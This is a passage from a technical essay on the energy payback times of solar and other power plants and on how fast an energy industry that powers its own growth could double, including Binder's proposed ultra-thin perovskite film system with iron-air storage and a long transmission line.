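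An industry that runs wholly on its own panels has no fuel-burning grid whose output it could replace. The conversion would not change the payback time if making a panel took only electricity, because it would multiply the energy invested and the energy produced by the same factor. But glassworks burn gas, steelworks burn coal and trucks burn diesel. In the published figures, a megajoule of electricity from the panel counts 2.9 times as much as a megajoule of gas burned in the glass furnace. An all-solar industry has to melt its glass with electricity, and it needs roughly one megajoule of electricity to replace each megajoule of gas.

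Smith and colleagues found that the Kansas benchmark plant takes 0.07 MJ of primary energy for each megajoule it generates over 30 years. Because output falls by 0.7% a year, the plant's total generation over that period is 27.1 times its first-year output. The primary energy invested is therefore 0.07 × 27.1, or 1.9, times the first year's output. Multiplying by the Kansas grid efficiency of 32.3% gives the published payback time of 0.6 years.

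To convert this to delivered electricity, assume that 70% of the primary energy went into generating electricity for factories and that the other 30% was fuel burned directly, roughly the proportions in the plant worked out above. The electric part shrinks to 32.3% of its primary value, and the fuel part stays as it is:

1.9 years × (0.70 × 0.323 + 0.30) = 1.0 year

The payback time rises from 0.6 years to about 1.0. It would be 1.1 years if electricity made up 60% of the primary energy, and 0.9 years at 80%. Dividing the unconverted primary energy by the electrical output, the mistake described earlier, would give 1.9 years.

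In Kansas sunlight, the plant in the table would have an energy payback time of roughly 0.7 years. The converted figure is higher partly because Smith and colleagues also count maintenance, replacement parts and dismantling, and partly because their panels are less efficient. Replacing fuel one for one with electricity is also an approximation. Electric furnaces may need less energy than gas furnaces because they lose no heat up a chimney, while making steel with hydrogen from electrolysis may take more energy than making it with coal.

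### Wind, nuclear and gas

The figures below for other power plants are rough estimates based on the masses of steel, concrete and equipment in typical plants. They again count a joule of fuel as equal to a joule of electricity. They assume that an onshore wind turbine delivers 35% of its rated output over the year, a nuclear plant 90% and a gas plant 85%.

| Plant | Energy to build (MJ per kW) | Yearly output (MJ per kW) | Payback time |
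|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, sunny site | 4,040 | 7,200 | 205 days |
| Solar with battery and line | 6,440 | 6,480 | 1 year |
| Wind on land | 5,100 | 11,000 | 170 days |
| Nuclear | 4,000 | 28,400 | 50 days |
| Gas | 1,500 | 26,800 | 20 days |

A kilowatt of nuclear capacity takes about as much energy to build as a kilowatt of solar panels, but it runs day and night, so it produces about four times as much energy in a year. The estimate for nuclear includes the first load of fuel, enriched in modern centrifuges. The gas-diffusion plants that used to enrich most uranium needed about fifty times as much electricity, which is one reason older studies give longer payback times. Based on published estimates, Binder describes payback times as around one year across present methods of energy production, so the table may leave out a good deal of the energy inputs for nuclear and gas.

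A gas plant seems to have the shortest energy payback time only because the calculation leaves out its fuel. It burns nearly two megajoules of gas for each megajoule of electricity, so if the gas counted as energy invested, the plant would never recover its investment. Leaving the gas out is reasonable as long as the industry can keep extracting it, but the industry must then also build wells and pipelines, and the gas is finite. The main disadvantage of nuclear power is its construction time. If a plant has a payback time of 50 days but takes six years to build, the energy invested in it is tied up for most of those six years before the plant produces any electricity, and the payback time doesn't include this delay.

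### Counting the whole economy

All of these figures start from a list of parts. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder instead starts from his tables of what each sector needs from the others, which draw on government data for 398 American industries. To model an economy that runs on sunlight, he replaces fuel with electricity throughout and builds the electricity sector from large solar plants, with robots and computers in place of human workers. He then calculates how much electricity the whole economy must use to build and maintain the equipment behind one unit of electricity output, which gives a payback time of 1.6 years.

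That is more than half a year longer than the converted figure for Kansas. Part of the difference comes from purchases that a list of parts leaves out. A panel maker buys machine repairs, packaging, software and engineering services, and the suppliers of these all use energy and have suppliers of their own. The robots and computers also use electricity, whereas the usual bottom-up study counts no energy for human labour.

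Some of the inputs recorded in the tables would be unnecessary without workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that the tables count a mining company's staff lunches, office space and driver's cabs as inputs to ore. Binder's calculation for the solar economy leaves out buildings and equipment that exist only to serve workers, so these don't explain the longer payback time.

The remaining difference may not be real. The tables record dollars rather than joules, and each sector is an average over many products, so a solar plant that costs more because of high profits or permit fees can look as if it took more energy to build. The tables also date from 2017, when panels were less efficient. For today's best plants, 1.6 years is probably somewhat too long, but a bottom-up figure of half a year is too short for an industry that must run entirely on its own electricity. A payback time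 of one to one and a half years, including batteries, seems a fair estimate for present technology at a good site.

Even the 1.6-year figure excludes the energy needed to build additional panel factories, steelworks and mines, which Binder counts separately. He calculates a payback time of only 30 days for the current American electricity sector, which burns a lot of gas and coal, but he counts the fuel supply in another sector. Switching to solar power makes electricity the slowest of the sectors he lists to replace itself and lowers the maximum growth rate of the whole automated economy from 1.15 to 0.48 per year.

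## From payback time to doubling time

A power plant's energy payback time is the energy needed to build it divided by the average power it delivers. For the solar plant at the sunny site in the previous section, this is 205 days. How quickly an industry can double depends on this time, how much of its output it reinvests, how long its plants last and how long they take to build.

### The basic limit

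Suppose an industry's plants deliver a total power P. A share f of their output, the reinvested share, goes into building more plants. In a short time dt, construction receives f × P × dt joules. Each new watt takes T joules, where T is the payback time in seconds, so the industry gains f × P × dt ÷ T watts. Dividing this gain by P and by dt gives the growth rate:

λ = f ÷ T

The doubling time is therefore 0.693 × T ÷ f. If the payback time is one year and all the output goes into new plants, the industry doubles in 0.69 years, or 253 days. A payback time of one and a half years, the upper end of the range that seemed reasonable for present technology, gives a doubling time of just over a year.

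A large industry can double in less than its energy payback time, because new plants start producing energy before that time is over and so help to build the rest. Discussions of solar growth often treat the payback time as the shortest possible doubling time, which is about 44% too long.

The doubling time equals the payback time T for a single plant that can build only whole copies of itself, because the plant takes the full T to collect the energy for a second one. Two plants together take only half of T to build a third, and three take a third of T to build a fourth, so going from two plants to four takes 0.83 T. Going from four to eight takes 0.76 T, and from eight to sixteen 0.73 T. The doubling time approaches a limit of 0.693 T as the number of plants rises, and for a field of a million panels it is practically at that limit.

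A large industry would take a full payback time, T, to double if it worked in batches, storing energy for all of T and then starting all its new plants on the same day. With two batches per payback time, it would double in 0.85 T. Real industries have little reason to work this way, since leaving finished panels idle delays the next ones.

### Consumption and wear

An industry that puts half of its output into new plants grows half as fast as one that reinvests all of it, so with a payback time of one year it doubles every 1.39 years. Open Source Ecology, a project that develops open-source machines, gives an example with a payback time of half a year and half the output reinvested. At the resulting growth rate of 1 per year, a "solar breeder" would grow from 1 megawatt to 20 terawatts in about 17 years. The half-year payback time is measured in primary energy. Measured in delivered electricity,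 it is about one year, and the same growth would take about 34 years.

Plants also wear out, and some of the new ones only replace them. If plants fail at random after a mean life L, the industry loses a fraction 1/L of its capacity per year, and the growth rate becomes:

λ = f ÷ T − 1 ÷ L

If equipment lasts 25 years on average, wear barely slows an industry that reinvests everything. With a payback time of one year, wear reduces the growth rate from 1 to 0.96 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 0.69 to 0.72 years. Wear matters more when the industry reinvests less. If it reinvests 20%, wear lengthens the doubling time from 3.5 to 4.3 years, and if it reinvests 4%, it can only maintain its size.

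An essay on self-replicating machines in the online collection Dercuano makes the same point about durability. A population of machines doesn't grow if each lasts only as long as it takes to build another, but once they last a few times longer, further durability adds little to growth. The essay suggests a copying time of one day and a mean life of eight copying times. By the formula above, random failures would then lengthen the doubling time by only 14%.

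The formula overstates the doubling time for short-lived plants that all last about equally long. With a payback time of one year and a mean life of two years, random failures give a doubling time of 1.39 years. If every plant instead ran for exactly two years, the industry would double in 0.87 years, because in a fast-growing industry few plants are old enough to fail.

### Lag

So far, each joule spent on construction has added to capacity at once. In practice, a smelter uses energy weeks or months before its metal becomes part of a working power plant. If the lag between spending the energy and the plant's first output is τ, today's new plants come from energy that the industry spent at time τ ago. The industry was smaller then by a factor of exp(λτ), so the growth rate must satisfy:

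λ × T × exp(λτ) = f

With a payback time of one year, full reinvestment and a lag of half a year, the growth rate is 0.70 per year. The lag raises the doubling time from 0.69 to 0.99 years.

Energy spent early slows growth more, because the industry could have used it for something that would start work sooner. A joule that goes into steel six months before the plant starts could instead have gone into finishing a panel that would spend those six months helping to build others. At a growth rate of 0.70 per year, the industry grows by a factor of 1.42 in half a year, so each joule spent six months before the plant starts counts as 1.42 joules spent when it starts. To grow quickly, the industry should leave steps that use a lot of energy as late as possible and keep stocks small, because storing metal for a month lengthens the lag as much as smelting it for a month does.

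The table shows the effect of each complication for a payback time of one year. The last row combines them by adding 1/L to the growth rate in front of the exponential.

| Industry with a payback time of one year | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, no wear or lag | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Half of the output reinvested | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| Mean plant life of 25 years | 0.96 | 0.72 |
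| Lag of half a year | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| All three complications | 0.37 | 1.85 |

Lag matters most when the payback time is short. The next table keeps the lag at 30 days and assumes full reinvestment.

| Payback time | Doubling time without lag | Doubling time with a 30-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 253 days | 273 days |
| 100 days | 69 days | 88 days |
| 10 days | 6.9 days | 20 days |
| 1 day | 0.7 days | 8.4 days |

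A month's delay lengthens the doubling time by only 8% if the payback time is a year, but nearly triples it if the payback time is ten days. With the same delay, cutting the payback time from ten days to one makes growth only a little more than twice as fast. When payback times are this short, engineers would gain more by speeding up deliveries than by saving energy.

Nuclear power already has this problem. Its payback time of roughly 50 days would allow a doubling time of 35 days if plants could be built instantly. If building takes six years, the doubling time is 1.1 years when the construction energy is used evenly over that period and 1.5 years when it is all used at the start.

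### One equation for different power plants

In *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure*, Kessides and Wade (2010) combined reinvestment, wear and construction time in a single equation for doubling time. They assumed that 20% of each technology's output went into building more of it, and took most of their data from a 2002 study of power plants in Japan. The doubling times were 1.3 years for coal, 1.5 for nuclear, 3.3 for hydropower, 28.5 for wind and 82.9 for solar.

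Coal and wind both returned six times the energy invested in them, but their payback times differed. Kessides and Wade (2011), in *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, attribute this to when the energy is needed. A wind turbine needs most of it before it produces anything, which gives a payback time of 3.39 years. A coal plant needs most of it year by year, for mining and transport, and the payback time for its construction is 0.15 years. The calculation doesn't count the energy in the coal itself.

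The solar doubling time was so long because panels then had an energy payback time of 4.76 years. With 20% of output reinvested, new panels added 4.2% to capacity each year, but a 30-year life removed 3.3%, so most new panels only replaced old ones. With today's payback time of about one year, roughly a fifth as long, the same equation gives a doubling time of 4.9 years, a seventeenth of the earlier result.

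The equation underestimates the doubling time for plants that take long to build. It assumes that a fixed fraction of the plants under construction is completed in each period, so some start operating almost at once. This is why it gives nuclear power a doubling time of 1.5 years despite a construction time of six years. If every plant took exactly six years to build, the doubling time would be 1.7 years if energy use were spread evenly over construction, and 2.4 years if all the energy were used at the start.

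### The solar industry's own energy balance

A fast-growing fleet of power plants can take more energy from the rest of the economy than it supplies, even if each plant eventually produces several times the energy used to build it. Pearce (2008), in *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology*, called this a "cannibalistic effect". If the payback time is five years and the fleet grows by 20% a year, building new plants takes as much energy as the whole fleet produces. In general, the fleet's energy surplus disappears when its growth rate reaches one divided by the payback time, which is the basic limit with a reinvested share of 1. Pearce assumes that new plants start producing only in the following year. With continuous reinvestment, the same fleet could grow by about 22% a year before its surplus disappeared.

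Pearce applied this to nuclear power. He calculated that nuclear capacity would have to grow by 10.5% a year from 2010 to 2050 to replace fossil fuels and meet new demand, and that a payback time of ten years would leave no surplus at that rate. The argument is sound, but a ten-year payback time is hard to defend for modern plants. The figure comes from estimates published in 1985, and it includes energy for fuel and dismantling as if builders had to supply it at the start, although a plant needs it only later in its life. With a payback time of one year, growth of 10.5% would use about a tenth of the fleet's output.

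*Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth* (Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi, 2010) distinguishes the critical growth rate, at which the fleet supplies no new energy, from a lower optimum rate, at which it supplies the most. An optimum exists because faster growth makes the fleet larger but leaves a smaller share of its output for other uses. For example, a fleet with a payback time of one year and no wear or lag can spare all of its original output after five years if it doesn't grow. At a growth rate of 0.5 per year, it is twelve times as large after five years and can spare half its output, or about six times the original output. At 0.8, it is 55 times as large and can spare a fifth, or about eleven times the original output. At 1.0, it is 148 times as large and can spare nothing. For such a fleet with a payback time of T years, the best growth rate over a horizon of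 H years is 1/T − 1/H, which approaches the critical rate as the horizon lengthens.

For decades the solar industry grew faster than its own energy output could have supported. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen et al., 2016) reports that installed capacity grew by an average of 45% a year from 1975 to 2014. At that rate, the industry uses more energy than it produces if the energy payback time is longer than 2.7 years. With the 4.1-year average that the 2015 meta-analysis found for single-crystal silicon, it would use about 50% more.

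Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University found a deficit of this kind in the photovoltaic industry. In 2008 the industry used 75% more energy to make and install panels than its existing panels produced, according to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013). Dale and Benson concluded that the industry "likely" became a net supplier of electricity in 2012, and they expected it to make up for the deficits of earlier years as early as 2015.

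Low-tech Magazine (2015) drew a harsher conclusion, that solar power had so far increased the world's energy use, and blamed this on making and installing panels in the wrong places. Location affects the payback time, but fast growth alone would have produced a deficit with the panels of that period. Each panel can still return the energy used to make it while the industry as a whole runs a cumulative deficit. The deficit shrinks as growth slows or payback times fall, and both have happened since.

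World solar capacity was about 1.6 terawatts at the start of 2024, according to IEA PVPS's *Trends Report 2024* (2024), and over 2.2 terawatts a year later. IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025) reports 601 gigawatts of new installations in 2024, up from 465 in 2023. The 2024 installations increased total capacity by about 38%, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.2 years.

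At the previous section's 4,040 MJ (1,120 kWh) per kilowatt, building the 601 gigawatts added in 2024 took about 670 terawatt-hours (TWh). The solar plants in place at the start of the year could produce about 2,135 TWh a year, and those in place at the end about 2,950 TWh, so the industry produced roughly 2,500 TWh during the year and construction used a little over a quarter of it. The parts list behind the 4,040 MJ leaves out some purchases, but even if construction had taken twice as much energy per kilowatt, nearly half of the output would have been left over. If the industry installed another 600 gigawatts in 2025, capacity would grow by 27%, and construction would take about a fifth of the output.

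At the world's average sunlight, these plants have a payback time of about ten months, which would allow a doubling time of seven months. The industry now grows at about a quarter of that rate, so something other than energy must be holding it back.

### Growth on borrowed energy

The basic limit assumes that the industry supplies all of its own energy, and neither solar nor wind power has ever done so. According to Kessides and Wade's older data, wind power could have grown by at most 23% a year, even if all of its output had gone into new turbines. World wind capacity grew by 28% to 42% a year from 1998 to 2002, so coal, gas and nuclear plants must have supplied the extra energy.

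Energy from outside helps most while an industry is small. Suppose an industry has 1 gigawatt of its own power, a payback time of one year and full reinvestment, and the grid supplies another 9 gigawatts for construction. The industry then has ten times as much energy as its own plants deliver, so it starts out growing ten times as fast as it would alone. Because the grid's contribution stays at 9 gigawatts, it matters less each time the industry's own power doubles.

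| Growth in the industry's own power | Time with 9 GW from the grid | Time without the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 GW | 35 days | 253 days |
| 2 to 4 GW | 61 days | 253 days |
| 4 to 8 GW | 98 days | 253 days |
| 8 to 16 GW | 141 days | 253 days |
| 16 to 32 GW | 181 days | 253 days |
| 32 to 64 GW | 211 days | 253 days |

With a constant outside supply of 9 gigawatts, the industry reaches 64 gigawatts in two years instead of a little over four. The time saved barely increases after that, because the supply has the same long-run effect as starting with 10 gigawatts instead of 1, which saves 2.3 years at most. To keep growing faster than its own energy allows, the industry would need an outside supply that grew as fast as it did.

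The existing grid could still power a large initial expansion of a new industry. World electricity demand averages 3.1 terawatts, according to the University of Michigan Center for Sustainable Systems' *Solar PV Energy* (2026). A tenth of that would supply enough energy to build about 2,400 gigawatts of solar plants a year, more than the world had at the start of 2025. There is therefore already enough energy to double solar capacity within a year, but the factories needed to do so don't yet exist.

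Repaying the energy would take only a small share of a growing industry's later output. At a growth rate of 1 per year, an industry becomes 20 times as large in three years, so a loan equal to its whole output today would equal only a twentieth of its output then.

### Fuel stocks and better technology

An industry that burns coal or gas can grow much faster than one that runs on its own solar panels, because it doesn't have to replace the energy it uses, but exponential growth soon exhausts the fuel. Kessides and Wade cite coal reserves that would last 137 years at the rate of use at the time. If coal use doubled every year, the same reserves would last less than seven years. The fuel would provide more energy if the industry used it to build solar plants. With a payback time of one year and a life of 25 years, a panel generates about 25 times the electricity used to make it.

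The limit also assumes that the payback time stays the same while the industry grows. On Fraunhofer ISE's experience curve, payback times fall by 12.8% with each doubling of cumulative production, so each doubling would take less time than the last. Starting from a payback time of one year, the first doubling would take 253 days, the second 221 and the tenth 74. Ten doublings would take four years instead of seven.

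If the same curve continued without end, infinitely many doublings would occur in less than five and a half years. This is impossible, so the curve must flatten at some point.

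## How short the payback time of a solar supply could become

We can't tell from an experience curve where it will flatten. Binder tried to find out by designing a solar supply with as little material as he thought would work. In his 2026 design, the panels take about ten days to generate the energy used to build them, the batteries and a 1,000 km power line, compared with about a year for a solar plant built today. Nobody has built the design, and at least one of its parts has never run for as long as the design requires.

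### Building for one year instead of 25

Solar panels have a glass sheet, an aluminium frame and a steel mounting so that they can survive decades of rain, wind and hail. An industry that doubles every month would gain little from this durability, because only about one in 4,000 of its panels would be more than a year old. Binder therefore designs every part of his system to last one year. Forethought lists cheap, disposable infrastructure among the topics of its interview with him.

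A payback time of days requires a material that absorbs light in a much thinner layer than silicon does. Leaving out the durable glass, frames and steel would cut the payback time of the desert solar plant worked out earlier only from 205 days to about 100, even if the bare cells survived and collected as much sunlight as before. Those parts took 2,100 of the plant's 4,040 MJ per kilowatt. More than half of the remaining energy goes into the silicon, which absorbs light so weakly that the wafer must be about 0.14 mm thick.

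Binder uses perovskites, a family of crystals that usually contain lead and iodine when used in solar cells. Half a micrometre of perovskite absorbs about 99% of the light it can use, so the layer can be almost 300 times thinner than a silicon wafer. His panel stacks two such layers in a tandem cell. The upper layer absorbs visible light, and the lower one absorbs the near-infrared light that passes through. Tandem cells of this kind have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory. Binder expects 22 to 25% from a finished panel and uses 25% in his calculation.

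### The panel

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, similar to the sheeting farmers spread over soil. A machine unrolls it on the ground and fixes it with steel staples. The table groups the layers in Binder's list by function.

| Part of the panel | Mass (g/m²) | Energy (MJ/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic sheets and filling | 67.8 | 1.90 |
| Aluminium oxide moisture barriers | 6.0 | 1.20 |
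| Silica coatings against scratches | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| Two perovskite layers | 4.8 | 0.29 |
| Electrical contacts and related layers | 5.9 | 0.17 |
| Steel staples | 11.0 | 0.14 |
| Forming and laminating the film | | 0.32 |
| **Total** | **99.5** | **4.08** |

A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre on average over day and night. The panel turns a quarter of this into electricity, and losses from dust, heat and wiring reduce that by a fifth, to 40 watts. Over a day that comes to 3.46 MJ per square metre. Dividing the 4.08 MJ needed to make a square metre of panel by this daily output gives a payback time of 1.2 days for the panel alone.

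Almost all of the improvement over present panels comes from using less material. An ordinary panel weighs 11.6 kg per square metre and, on the figures used earlier, takes about 530 MJ per square metre to make, or 46 MJ/kg. Binder's film takes nearly the same energy per kilogram, 41 MJ/kg, but weighs less than a hundredth as much per square metre. He argues that designers have the most room to save energy by making layers thinner, because energy per kilogram differs by roughly a factor of ten among solid materials, while thickness can differ by factors of thousands. Moore reached a similar conclusion in 1956, writing that self-copying machines should be very thin.

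Even in this film, the perovskite accounts for only 7% of the energy. Most of the rest goes into keeping out water and holding the film together for a year.

### Cables, converters and distance

Copper cables carry the current from the panels to a converter in the middle of each one-hectare field. The cables add 0.51 MJ per square metre of panel to the energy needed to build the supply. The converter, which raises the voltage from 1,500 volts to the level of a long-distance line, adds another 1.43 MJ, about a third of it in its copper windings. Both have to handle the noon peak, which is about five times the average output. Together they raise the payback time from 1.2 to 1.7 days.

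A modern converter would use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an industry that doubles in weeks. Binder therefore uses ordinary silicon, although the converter then needs an iron core 2.7 times as heavy.

A long power line takes far more energy to build than the solar film that feeds it. For each kilowatt it carries, one kilometre of Binder's line contains 2.9 g of aluminium conductor and 13 g of steel in its towers, and takes 0.44 MJ to build. A thousand kilometres therefore takes 440 MJ and 16 kg of material per kilowatt, while the film that produces the kilowatt takes about 100 MJ and weighs 2.5 kg.

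Engineers can't simply make the wires thinner, because thin wires waste more power. The share of power a line loses is proportional to its length and the power it carries, and inversely proportional to the wire's cross-section and the square of the voltage. Binder's line runs at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential and loses about 10% of its power per 1,000 km. A higher voltage would allow thinner wires but need taller and heavier towers, and the total energy is lowest at about the voltage he chose.

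Without batteries, the line would also have to carry all of the power during the day. Resistive loss grows with the square of the current. If the current follows half a sine wave by day and is zero at night, the average of its square is π²/4, or about 2.5, times that of a steady current delivering the same energy, so the line needs about 2.5 times as much conductor for the same loss. A system with 1,000 km of line and no storage has a payback time of 12.3 days.

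An industry could avoid much of this by building its smelters beside the panels. A line that carries one kilowatt over 1,000 km takes about 500 MJ to build, once losses are included. The same kilowatt could make 1.6 kg of aluminium a day. For each kilogram of metal, bringing in two kilograms of alumina and taking the metal away by rail over the same distance uses about 0.9 MJ, so the smelter could run for nearly a year before its freight had used as much energy as building the line. However, freight takes longer than electricity to arrive, and the trains and tracks also take energy to build.

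### Storage

Adding storage to the 1,000 km system lowers its payback time from 12.3 to 10.4 days, because the line can then carry a steady current. Factories beside the panels don't need a long line, so adding storage raises the payback time from 1.7 to 4.3 days.

| Length of line | No storage | With storage | No storage, thermodynamic floor | With storage, thermodynamic floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
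| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 0.4 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days | 0.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days | 2.3 days | 2.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 4.3 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days | 15.3 days | 9.9 days |

The 1,000 km system with storage has a payback time of 10.4 days. The line accounts for nearly six of those days, the batteries for two, the film for 1.8, and the cables and converters for the remaining 0.8. The film takes 1.8 days because the system needs about 50% more of it than it would without losses in the line and the batteries.

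Batteries generally take much more energy to build than they can hold. The strength of a material's chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram can store and also determines how much energy it takes to make the material. Binder reduces the energy needed to build a battery by storing energy in iron ore, which takes almost no energy to obtain. His iron-air battery turns iron oxide into metallic iron when it charges and lets the iron rust again when it discharges. Building the battery takes 3.8 MJ for each megajoule it can deliver, and the design includes enough batteries to store about half a day's supply.

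The largest part of those 3.8 MJ is the first charge, at 1.44 MJ. Turning fresh ore into metal takes three electrons per iron atom. When the battery discharges, the iron returns only two electrons, because it goes back to a less oxidised form than the ore. Later charges also need only two, so the energy used to supply the third electron in the first charge is never recovered. The nickel mesh in the air electrode takes another 0.81 MJ.

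The iron-air battery returns only about 55% of the energy put into it, whereas lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90%. But lithium-ion batteries take far more energy to build. At the 600 MJ per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier, enough of them to store half a day's supply would add about 84 days to the payback time, compared with two days for iron-air. Even at 300 MJ per kilowatt-hour, they would add 42 days. The ten-day result therefore depends more on storage that takes little energy to build than on the perovskite film.

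Half a day's storage covers an ordinary night but not a run of cloudy days. Each extra day of storage would add about 3.8 days to the payback time, since it takes 3.8 MJ to build storage for 1 MJ. Factories that can slow down in bad weather would need less storage. Others, such as aluminium smelters, can't go without power for long because their molten metal and salt would solidify.

### The thermodynamic floor of the design

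If making each material took only the least energy that physics allows, the 1,000 km system with storage would have an energy payback time of 3.4 days, about a third of the time with current processes. The calculation uses Binder's list of materials and their masses. A thinner film or a lighter tower could reduce the payback time below 3.4 days, but no improvement in smelting or chemistry could. A real industry is unlikely to come very close to this limit, since the calculation counts copper, for example, as needing no energy.

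The film could take more energy to make than the table suggests, because of its plastic. Binder's figures for polyethylene, 28 MJ/kg in practice and 17.5 MJ/kg at minimum, fit production from coal, oil or gas. An industry that took its carbon from carbon dioxide would have to supply at least the energy that burning the plastic releases, about 45 MJ/kg. If the real process took about 90 MJ/kg, the film would need twice as much energy in total as the table gives, and the payback time at 1,000 km would rise to about 12 days.

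### Lags

With full reinvestment and no delays, a payback time of 10.4 days gives a growth rate of 35 per year, or a doubling time of about a week. Binder also estimates the energy-weighted average lag and applies the correction derived in the previous section.

| Design | Average lag | Growth rate without lag (per year) | Growth rate with lag (per year) | Doubling time with lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
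| 0 km, no storage | 1.8 days | 210 | 109 | 2.3 days |
| 0 km, with storage | 2.7 days | 85 | 54 | 4.7 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 2.1 days | 30 | 26 | 9.7 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 2.4 days | 35 | 29 | 8.7 days |

These rates leave out the energy needed to build the factories, which slows growth further.

About two-thirds of the energy goes into the system only a day or two before it starts producing power. The industry can't shorten that wait much, because a field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, the longest step on Binder's list, but these metals account for only about 4% of the energy.

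Such short lags require robots that are always available, factories next to one another and parts that arrive exactly when needed. Binder also considers delays in loading, storing and moving materials, which pass through two or three transport links between mine and solar field. With a ten-day delay on each link, the 1,000 km system with storage would double in roughly 19 days. If 100 days passed between using the energy and switching on the panels, the system would take about 40 days to double, more than four times as long as with Binder's lags.

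### Will the film survive outdoors?

Water, oxygen, heat and strong light all damage perovskites. The lower layer of a tandem like Binder's normally contains tin as well as lead, and tin reacts easily with oxygen. Most perovskite panels on sale keep the cells behind glass, so their lifetimes are little guide to how long a bare plastic film would last. Binder counts perovskite tandems among the technologies that manufacturers don't yet produce on a large scale. A year at his site amounts to about 1,750 hours of full sunlight, and the cells would heat up and cool down every day. Tests under steady laboratory lamps don't reproduce that daily cycle.

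The film would have to fail within a week or two to seriously slow the growth of a fast-growing industry. If it lasted a month instead of a year, replacing it would use about 6% of the system's output, because making it takes less than two days' output. Even after growth stopped, rebuilding the whole 1,000 km system every year would use about 3% of its output.

Wind may be a bigger problem. A square metre of the film weighs about as much as an apple, and a breeze of 1.3 metres per second exerts enough pressure to support that weight. A gust of 30 metres per second exerts about 550 times as much pressure. Most of the wind would pass over a flat film, but some could get under an edge or a wrinkle. The 11 g of steel per square metre weighs less than one garden staple, and even a garden staple would probably pull out of loose sand in a storm. The anchoring could probably be made stronger, since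 ten times as much steel would add only about half a day to the payback time.

Hail on stony ground could puncture the plastic film or crack its brittle oxide barriers and let water in, though it can't shatter the film as it shatters glass. The energy needed to make the barriers is also the least certain energy figure for the panel. Binder assumes 200 MJ/kg and a coating process faster than the one makers of flexible electronics use today. If the barriers took ten times as much energy, the payback time at 1,000 km would rise from 10 to about 15 days.

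### What real solar films achieve

The idea of a solar film that quickly recovers the energy used to make it is older than Binder's design. In 2012, *Solar cells with one-day energy payback for the factories of the future* proposed printing polymer cells without scarce elements or high-temperature processing, at a rate of one gigawatt of capacity a day. In *Sustainable Solar Solution*, a data sheet on organic solar cells, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology projects payback times of a few days, because a square metre needs only about 0.1 g of semiconductor.

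Real films have taken much longer to pay back their energy. A Danish project described by Energiforskning.dk built a solar park with replaceable polymer foil on durable wooden scaffolds, aiming for a payback time of less than a year. For a 250-square-metre platform, researchers calculated 277 days in Denmark and 180 days in southern Spain. When they measured the output of foil mounted on a tube, the payback time was 1.1 years. Heliatek, a manufacturer, claims in *Ultra-low carbon footprint* that its own solar film has a payback time of less than six months.

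The Danish foil's main weakness was its low efficiency. Its 88 square metres of active cells produced a peak of about 1.3 kilowatts, or 1.5% of full sunlight. At Binder's 25% efficiency, foil that took the same energy to make and install would have had a payback time in Spain of about 11 days instead of 180. That is still six times his 1.7 days for a system without storage or a long line. The comparison is rough because some of the difference comes from the durable wooden platform, and the Danish figure may count primary energy. If Binder's film, cables and converters took six times as much energy as he estimates, the 1,000 km system with storage would have a payback time of about 24 days.

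The Danish project does support one of Binder's assumptions. Its workers could lay or remove more than 100 metres of foil a minute, so installation need not take long if machines can prepare the ground as quickly.

### Estimates without a prototype

Binder developed the design with help from Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic. He warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but argues that a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials and components. This spread reduces the effect of random errors, since an overestimate for copper can offset an underestimate for plastic. It doesn't correct for missing items that engineers would discover only by building the design, such as drainage, cleaning, spare parts or thicker film. Nearly all such additions would lengthen the payback time.

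The power line takes more than half of the energy. It is also the best understood item, because it consists of aluminium wires on steel towers, and engineers have built such lines for decades. If everything else took three times as much energy as Binder estimates, the payback time would be about 20 days.

Binder considers the life of a battery catalyst his biggest open assumption. The catalyst, made of iron, nitrogen and carbon, helps the battery take in oxygen as it discharges. Researchers have shown that it works for hundreds of hours, but a battery that discharges for 12 hours every night would need it for more than 4,000 hours a year. The consequences of failure seem small, because a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from about 55% to 50%, and the extra panels to compensate would add only a few hours to the payback time.

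Given these uncertainties, two to four weeks seems a safer estimate of the payback time than ten days for a system with a long transmission line and half a day's storage. Even four weeks would be less than a tenth of the payback time of present plants, but it depends on both the thin film and batteries that take little energy to make.

### Is today's payback time a floor?

In a debate in the comments on Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, one reader cited the 2015 meta-analysis of solar panels and called its payback times of one to four years a "hard limit". The reader argued that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself in less than a year because it has to make the panels for its copy, and that storage and the energy needed to build the factory would raise this to several years. The reader put the limit for wind power at about half a year.

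Energy payback time does limit growth for a given kind of panel, although a large industry with a payback time of one year could double in about eight months. But the meta-analysis covered panels that manufacturers had designed to be cheap and last for decades, so we can't infer from its results how much energy a panel must take to build.

Another commenter replied that no physical law fixes the payback time at a year, since duckweed can double in days. The first commenter mostly agreed, but wrote that efficiency can't rise much further, so any large improvement has to come from using less energy to make the panel. They said this could continue only until the panel became too fragile to survive a windstorm. A third commenter thought that glass takes a large part of the energy needed to make a panel, and that thin films would therefore shorten the payback time. Glass accounts for only 13%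 of the energy in the plant worked out earlier, but the case for thin films doesn't depend on glass alone.

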